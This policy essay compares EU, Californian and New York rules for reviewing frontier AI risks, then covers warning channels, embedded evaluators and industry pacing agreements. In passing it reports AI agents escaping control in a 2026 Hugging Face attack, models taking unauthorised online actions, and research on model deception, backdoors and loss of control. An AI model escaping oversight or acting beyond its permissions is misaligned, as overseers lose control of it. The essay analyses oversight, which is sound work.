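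The Commission could not yet use its enforcement powers, which include recalling models, when Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026. Those powers began on a fixed date, 2 August 2026, which ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) had set out a year earlier. The Commission made its first demands for information at the end of August. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received them. Only about ten of the companies had to answer questions about safety, and about 20 had to answer questions about copyright, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*.

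### Changing the compute threshold

The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold, and Article 51 of the Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for instance because of better algorithms or more efficient hardware. It does this through a delegated act, a kind of regulation that doesn't need a new law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, normally have three months to object and can extend this by three more. This is much faster than amending a law in California, but the Act sets no deadline or numerical trigger for using the power. In July 2026 the threshold was still 10^25.

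Part of the difficulty may be that there are good reasons to move the threshold in either direction. Efficiency gains mean that a smaller training run can now produce a dangerous model, which is a reason to lower it. But more and more ordinary models also pass 10^25, so a threshold meant to pick out only the most advanced ones might have to rise. A single compute threshold can't both include dangerous smaller models and exclude ordinary larger ones. The Commission can partly address this by classifying an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, taking into account its capabilities and how many people use it.

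The EU AI Act's general reviews are slower. As adopted in 2024, the Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses of AI, but to evaluate the law as a whole only by August 2029 and every four years after that. If the recent pace continued, the length of the software tasks that models can complete would grow about 15,000-fold in four years. This extrapolation is only illustrative, but it shows how much the EU depends on its faster procedures.

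### The three regimes side by side

| | Fixed reviews | Event triggers | Who decides | What a trigger can force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Framework every year; summaries of internal risk normally every three months; state advice on definitions every year from 2027 | New or substantially modified model; material change to the framework; critical safety incident | The developer sets the thresholds; the attorney general can sue | Reports, and mitigation only if the developer's own framework requires it |
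| New York, from January 2027 | Framework every year; summaries of internal risk normally every three months; disclosure statement every two years; state report every year from 2028 | The same as in California, plus changes of ownership for the disclosure statement | The developer sets the thresholds; a state office can add reporting rules; the attorney general can sue | The same as in California |
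| EU, for developers that follow the Code | Framework at least every 12 months; reports on the most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions | Trigger points in development; grounds to doubt that a model is safe; serious incidents; qualified alerts | The developer judges first; the Commission can investigate and overrule it | Mitigation, restriction or withdrawal, as well as reports |

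### A dangerous capability two months after the review

Suppose a large developer finishes its yearly framework review on 15 January 2027 and sends the AI Office an updated Model Report the same day. On 15 March, its testers discover that a model already on sale can break into well-defended company networks without human help, though nobody has misused the model yet. It took more than 10^26 operations to train, so all three regimes cover it.

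In California and New York, the discovery does not by itself require the developer to tell the state. If the developer's framework promises stronger safeguards at this level, the developer must provide them on the schedule it set for itself. It can continue without adding them if the framework only promises to consider them and it has done so. It must still avoid misleading statements, so it could hardly keep telling the public that the model can't carry out such attacks.

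If the developer's own staff use the model and the developer has assessed the risk of that use, its next dated duty is to send the state a summary, which should arrive by the middle of June on the normal schedule. Otherwise the next date is the framework review on 15 January 2028, ten months after the discovery. At the recent pace, task length would grow about 7.5-fold in that time. The gap could be longer if "once per year" means once per calendar year, because a developer could then hold one review in January 2027 and the next in December 2028.

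In the EU, duties start as soon as the developer has reasonable grounds to think that the discovery has seriously weakened its argument for the model's safety. In this case that is probably 15 March or a few days later. The developer has to fully reassess the model, decide whether the risk is still acceptable and, if it isn't, add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it. It also has to update the Model Report within a "reasonable amount of time" and give the new version to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. If the discovery suggests that the framework is inadequate, the developer has to reassess the framework too, without waiting for January.

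If the developer delays, the six-month rule still requires an updated report by 15 July. By then four months will have passed, enough for about 2.2-fold growth. So even if the developer ignores its triggers, the EU deadline comes six months before the American framework review.

The result changes if the capability comes from a planned update instead of a discovery. In California and New York, if the update is a substantial modification, the developer must publish summaries of its risk assessment by the day of release. In the EU, the developer must finish the full assessment and the updated report before release, and may release the update only if the risk is acceptable.

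Now suppose that on 1 April criminals use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies. Under the Code, the developer would have two days to report the disruption if it was serious and irreversible, and ten days to report the death either way. In California and New York, it probably wouldn't have to report the incident, because a single death caused by criminals is below the catastrophic level and the developer has not lost control of the model. If a model escaped its developer's control and killed someone, New York's 72-hour deadline would be the shortest of the three, but it probably wouldn't apply to this attack.

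The American laws work better when a developer uses a model only internally. The Code calls for tests during development, but a Model Report is due only before a release. California and New York require regular summaries of the risks from internal use, so a state official might read about an unreleased model's hacking ability months before the AI Office does.

### Real adaptation and repeated reviews

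The yearly framework review is the weakest part of both the California and New York laws. A developer has to publish a material change, but it doesn't have to publish a review that led to none, or say what it examined. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell a careful review from a quick reading, and McCray and colleagues had trouble checking such promises even at public agencies. The duty also adds little for a company such as Anthropic, which already revises its policy more often than the law requires. It may matter more for developers that would otherwise publish a framework and never revisit it.

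California's yearly advice on definitions is more useful because officials have to question the measure itself. But the advice isn't binding, and the definitions determine only which developers and models the law covers. Lowering the compute threshold would cover more models without requiring any new safeguards for them. New York can adapt faster because its office can write rules, but these rules concern what developers report and publish. Another bill from Gounardes, the New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), would have the office set minimum standards for the frameworks, though the regulations wouldn't be due until July 2028.

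The EU's arrangement adapts more fully, because new evidence can change what a developer may do with its model. It also makes the best use of dates, which set the longest permitted gap between updates. Its main weakness is that the developer is the first to decide whether there are "reasonable grounds" for an update and what counts as a "reasonable" time to make it. METR and Anthropic took months to settle whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold that was at least partly numerical. A dispute over whether something has "materially undermined" a safety argument could easily take as long.

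The Commission has been preparing to make such judgements itself. It hired METR, Epoch AI and the testing company EquiStamp to help its officials spot signs that models might escape human control, according to The Irish Times' *‘You should freak out’*. But Virkkunen acknowledged in October that advanced models were becoming harder to evaluate, and that evaluating them takes talent, expertise and time.

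### The objection from legal certainty

Many lawyers and developers would say that a law with changing thresholds is hard to obey. A training run takes months, and if the Commission lowered its threshold halfway through, a developer could face duties it had not planned for. Hochul's complaint about the original RAISE Act was also about clarity, and it led to changes in the law.

The best reply is that the law's coverage changes even if its compute threshold stays fixed, because more efficient training lets more capable models fall below the threshold every year. Nobody could be sure which dangers the law covered, even though its text was clear.

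Developers mainly need to know who can change a threshold, on what grounds and with how much notice. A government can commit to all of this and still keep the power to change the threshold. For example, it could apply a lower compute threshold only to training runs that begin at least six months after the announcement. Banks can get 12 months before a higher capital buffer applies. That much notice would also be reasonable for a change in who has to publish a framework, but it would be too long for an urgent safeguard.

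The California Legislature took account of the objection in its rules for the yearly advice. The Department of Technology must consider whether developers could tell before training a model that the law would cover them, how easily they could work this out, and whether outsiders could check it. These are good criteria, but they all favour compute over capability, which is the better guide to danger.

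This is a reason to use compute only to decide which developers must test their models and report the results, where knowing in advance matters most, and to base the required safeguards on the models' capabilities.

Vague triggers seem a bigger threat to legal certainty than changing numbers. A developer that has to act on "reasonable grounds" can't be sure the AI Office will see the evidence the same way, and the office can't easily prove that the developer should have acted sooner. The Code's list of conditions helps both sides if the developer makes it specific. For example, if a Model Report states that the safety argument fails once the model can take over a realistic test network without help, the developer knows when it has to act, and the AI Office can ask to see the test.

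## Who receives a warning, and who has to act on it

Suppose a developer discovers that its model can break into hospital networks and decides to warn someone. The warning helps only if it reaches people who can repair the hospitals' software or hold back the model.

The people who find a danger often have no authority over it. METR could conclude that Anthropic might have crossed its research threshold, but it could only publish that view. In other cases, officials have the authority to act but can't see the evidence. California's attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but has to learn of the breach first. A warning can also reach the right official, with good evidence, and fail because nobody prepared a response. For example, a hospital may learn of a software flaw but have no staff to install the fix.

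### Finders, coordinators and defenders

In computer security, someone who finds a flaw in a program usually can't repair it, and announcing it publicly would help attackers first. By long-standing practice, the finder tells the maker privately, and the maker prepares a repair before the flaw becomes public. In the roles defined by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, a finder identifies the flaw, a defender is responsible for protecting systems against attack, and a coordinator can help the others handle the information. NTIA calls the time from discovery until nobody can exploit the flaw "exposure", and the aim is to keep it short.

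O’Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, adapted these roles to AI. They wrote for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and "dual-use" means that a capability can serve both harmful and useful ends. Three of them turned the idea into advice for Congress in the Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security*. In the hospital example, it would work roughly like this:

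1. The finder, perhaps a tester at the developer, sends the evidence to the coordinator before the public hears of it.
2. The coordinator judges how urgent the report is and passes it to the people who need it. The memo wanted Congress to fund an office for this in the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls exports, and to make developers of advanced models report to it.
3. The defenders act. Here they would be the government's cybersecurity agency, the makers of the software and the hospitals. The memo borrows from the way the United States protects critical infrastructure, where a particular agency is responsible for each sector.

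Kraprayoon, O'Brien and Ee write in *An Early Warning System For AI-Powered Threats To National Security* that the purpose of a warning is to give defenders as much time as possible before the information comes out or leaks. Defenders would also hear about useful capabilities through the same channel, since a model that finds flaws can also help repair them.

In computer security the coordinator is optional, because whoever finds a flaw usually knows who made the program. AI has a greater need for one, because a tester who finds that a model can help make a pathogen can't be expected to know which DNA suppliers to call. There may also be no flaw to fix. The developer can restrict its own model, but if a rival will have the same capability within months, the people at risk have to strengthen their defences anyway.

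The coordinator also has to decide how many people to tell. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the report, the chance of a leak is about 5% with five recipients and about 40% with 50.

### Mehta's reporting channel

Mehta, who proposed the bank-style buffers, also proposes a channel of this kind for models that companies use internally. Finders would include companies' own testers, outside testers, independent researchers and government evaluators. They would report dangerous capabilities, signs that a model is escaping control, security breaches such as the theft of a model, and alignment failures such as hidden backdoors. Each report would describe where the model is in use, the evidence, and how well the company has secured the model, without revealing trade secrets.

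The Bureau of Industry and Security would receive the reports, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, would assess them. The two agencies would rank each report by how much damage the model could do, whether anyone has confirmed the problem, and whether other companies have seen something similar. The last check is a good reason to have a coordinator. A company that sees one trick defeat its safeguards may treat it as an isolated fault, but an office that receives reports of the same trick from two companies can warn the rest.

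Reports would then go to one of four working groups, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, and the theft or sabotage of models. Each group would have a written plan, which might involve isolating a model from networks, withdrawing people's access, correcting versions already in use or, in extreme cases, taking the matter to the National Security Council. Government evaluators and outside experts would serve alongside company staff, who would step aside when their own employer's report came up. Mehta proposes testing the plans in exercises, for example by staging the theft of a model and timing the groups' response. Officials would review the reporting form at least once a year, and sooner if a new kind of danger appeared.

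However, neither agency can enforce anything or make companies report. A working group could have a good plan for isolating a model but be unable to make the company follow it. Mehta therefore proposes a voluntary pilot that Congress could later turn into law, and admits that CAISI's current focus on standards and innovation may not suit this role.

The opposite danger is a coordinator with too much power. Mehta worries that a government could use the reports to spy on companies, demand backdoors or punish a developer that had fallen out of favour. The worry is plausible. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company had refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A federal judge later called the move "Orwellian". A company in that position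 will hesitate to volunteer evidence of what its models can do. Mehta's remedies include legal limits on how officials may use the reports, a ban on collecting model weights or users' data, court review, and automatic expiry unless Congress renews the system.

### What governments can see now

CAISI already tests many models before release. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give it early access, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their 2024 agreements. Meta was not among the five. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so testers can see what a thief or a determined attacker could get out of the model. But the agreements are voluntary, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that CAISI had no permanent legal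 standing.

On 2 June, President Trump issued the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order directs agencies to develop a classified test of models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to set a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. The order creates no power to require a licence or approval. A month earlier, the administration had reportedly been considering compulsory reviews.

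The order does more for defenders. It gave the Treasury and other agencies 30 days to form a clearinghouse that would look for software flaws, confirm them and organise repairs. The clearinghouse is probably the closest the United States has come to the coordinator proposed in 2024, but it collects reports about software rather than AI models and does not cover biological weapons or loss of control.

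Thirty days is a short lead time. If testers need 15 days and officials need five more to reach the right people, defenders have ten days left. That is enough time to install an existing fix, but not to replace a hospital's outdated equipment.

The public can't judge how well the access arrangement works. The White House finished the details in August but had not released them by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the test secret avoids showing attackers which abilities to look for, but officials could also raise the threshold without anyone outside noticing.

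Britain's AI Security Institute can test models and publish its findings, but it isn't a regulator. It has tested models before release since at least 2024, when it and its American counterpart held their first joint evaluation, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reported that the model completed 90% of the non-expert cybersecurity tasks but only 36% of the apprentice-level ones. Testers also got it to give answers that its safeguards should have prevented. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* reports that the British institute has more recently documented unauthorised online actions by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

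The European Commission can restrict or recall models, and its scientific panel can send it alerts. But it relies on hired specialists such as METR for technical help, and it normally gets a developer's full report only shortly before a release. It may therefore learn of a dangerous model later than American officials, who may see one early without being able to stop it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

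In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with lasting access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

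Six METR employees now have Anthropic hardware, office space and broad access to internal systems, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story published by NDTV. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute any redactions.

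SecureBio, which is checking the chapter on biological and chemical weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has less freedom than some other evaluators because it needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more freedom after that review. The blogger thezvi welcomes the arrangements but thinks the companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, because they have intellectual property to protect.

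The comparison with bank supervisors also overstates the evaluators' authority. A bank supervisor works for a regulator that can fine the bank or restrict its business. METR's staff are inside Anthropic because Anthropic invited them. They are well placed to find problems, and they can report anything alarming to its managers and, within limits, the public, but they can't require the company to act.

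The White House announced a wider pledge on 29 September. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a two-page accord with the president, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Under the accord, companies that train frontier models should monitor them, have an internal team and then an outside auditor or evaluator check the monitoring, and report everything to an independent committee of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it created no legal duties. Warnings would go to the company's own board, so a government might never hear of them.

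| Arrangement | In place | Promised or missing |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by CAISI | Agreements with five companies and more than 40 evaluations by May | Permanent legal standing, and power to demand access or stop a release |
| Early access under the executive order | Rules that officials finished in August | Any duty to take part; the rules were still secret in September |
| Evaluators at Anthropic | Six METR staff with broad access | Similar access for other evaluators |
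| Evaluators at OpenAI | A public commitment | The same employee-like access |
| White House accord | Six signatures | Any legal duty to carry out the audits |
| European Commission | Enforcement powers and hired specialists | A restriction or recall based on them |

### Why nobody wants to slow down alone

Some warnings are about the speed of the whole industry, and no single company can respond to them adequately. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He is about as senior as someone raising a warning can be, but he has no say over Google or xAI.

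Imagine two developers that can each either slow down or race. If they move at the same speed, each earns 10. If only one races, it earns 15 and the other 5. Each developer that races also creates a risk that costs both of them 4 on average. The first developer's results are:

| | The other slows down | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It slows down | 10 | 1 |
| It races | 11 | 2 |

Each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. So both race and get 2, although both would get 10 if both slowed down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the same comparison. The table leaves out the harm to everyone else, which a selfish company would ignore.

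A fairly small penalty would change the outcome. Each developer gains only 1 by racing, so racing is no longer worthwhile once the average penalty is above 1. A fine of 2 is enough if inspectors catch more than half of the cheats, but even a fine of 10 isn't enough if they catch fewer than one in ten. This is why proposals to slow AI down emphasize checking compliance so heavily.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government for help with the dilemma. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked it to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signatures the day after the statement came out. The signers included Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao.

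The statement's signers wanted the option of buying time if AI research outpaces people's ability to understand or control the results, but they did not jointly call for a slowdown. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* shows that they disagreed about much else. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the tools themselves. Leo Gao of OpenAI went much further, writing that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race", as quoted in Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

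OpenAI responded that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. That is easy to agree with because OpenAI set no threshold or date.

### Amodei's plan for pacing

In his September essay, Amodei went further than the employees' statement and asked companies to slow down now. One reason was that AI had been speeding up AI research since the summer. The other was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 1,200 agents escaped and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to *AI Pacing Agreements* by the law firm Holland & Knight.

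He thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much about controlling dangerous ones. He now argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk, because researchers can study deception and cheating in current models.

His plan starts with embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with government support, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Eventually, democracies would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. In his November essay he proposed legislation that would include a waiting period before new models help build their successors, compulsory risk assessments, safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further, and government authority to block unsafe models, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI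 Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

The power to block a model would do the most to connect a warning with a response. Under a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in September, the Commerce Department could ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and weak safeguards, relying on an independent evaluator's assessment. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects that the bill would override state laws without setting a very strong federal standard in return. Going through a court protects companies from arbitrary officials, but it could take longer than the danger allows. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, includes emergency restrictions for imminent catastrophic risk, according to amuseonx in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*.

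Others think Amodei asks for too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control. Amodei thinks a pause would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

### Competition law and the power of incumbents

Rival AI companies that agree to slow development may be breaking the law. Holland & Knight explains that a court could treat such an agreement as a plan to restrict output or slow innovation, which the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, can forbid. Existing exemptions for joint research give only partial protection. Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let companies discuss joint limits, as Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers,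 regulators and some smaller companies are wary of the waiver because it could strengthen the largest companies.

The objection is sound, but it applies mainly to private agreements. If a government sets the limit, the companies don't have to agree among themselves. A company can also act alone, as Anthropic did with its 14-day wait, but that puts it back in the prisoner's dilemma.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues more broadly that heavy rules would stifle new companies while Anthropic could easily afford them. It also questions the evaluators' independence. It reports that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, and that Anthropic is paying Accenture, another evaluator, $1 billion over five years.

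Legislators can largely answer the first point by exempting small companies. Under the FRONTIER Act, only developers that have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years would need continuous outside assessment. The concern about independence is harder to dismiss. METR has criticized Anthropic's reports, which is some evidence of METR's independence, but a company that chooses its own evaluators can avoid the toughest ones. A regulator could instead choose the evaluators and pay them from a levy on the industry.

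### Verification and China

Checking is difficult even among willing companies, because they may mean different things by pacing. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call but added that research itself was unlikely to slow, and that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse by customers but would not address models that speed up research inside the company, which was one of Amodei's main concerns.

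thezvi doubts that anyone could write a requirement for risk reports that a reluctant company would find hard to game. An evaluator with good access would notice more than a reader of reports, but still has to know what counts as a violation. A rule such as "no new model helps to train another for 60 days" is easier to check than a promise to go at a responsible speed, since evaluators can look at the logs.

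Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The Indian Express explains in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that Amodei would keep restricting China's access to advanced chips and protect American models from theft and copying. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power.

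How long a lead lasts depends on how much the leader slows down. Suppose Chinese developers are eight months behind and keep their pace. If American developers slow by half, they lose half a month of their lead every month, so it lasts 16 months. If they slow by a quarter, it lasts 32 months. The lead would last longer if Chinese developers partly copy American ones, because they would slow down too, but stolen models would shorten it. So the China objection is strong against a long halt by the United States alone but much weaker against a moderate slowdown.

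An agreement with China would need checks that both governments trust, and nobody has shown how to make them work. A hotline for reporting AI incidents is a more modest measure, and Amodei noted in November that the White House had taken steps to establish one with China. It wouldn't verify anything or oblige either side to act, but officials would at least know whom to call if a model escaped in one country and began attacking computers in the other.
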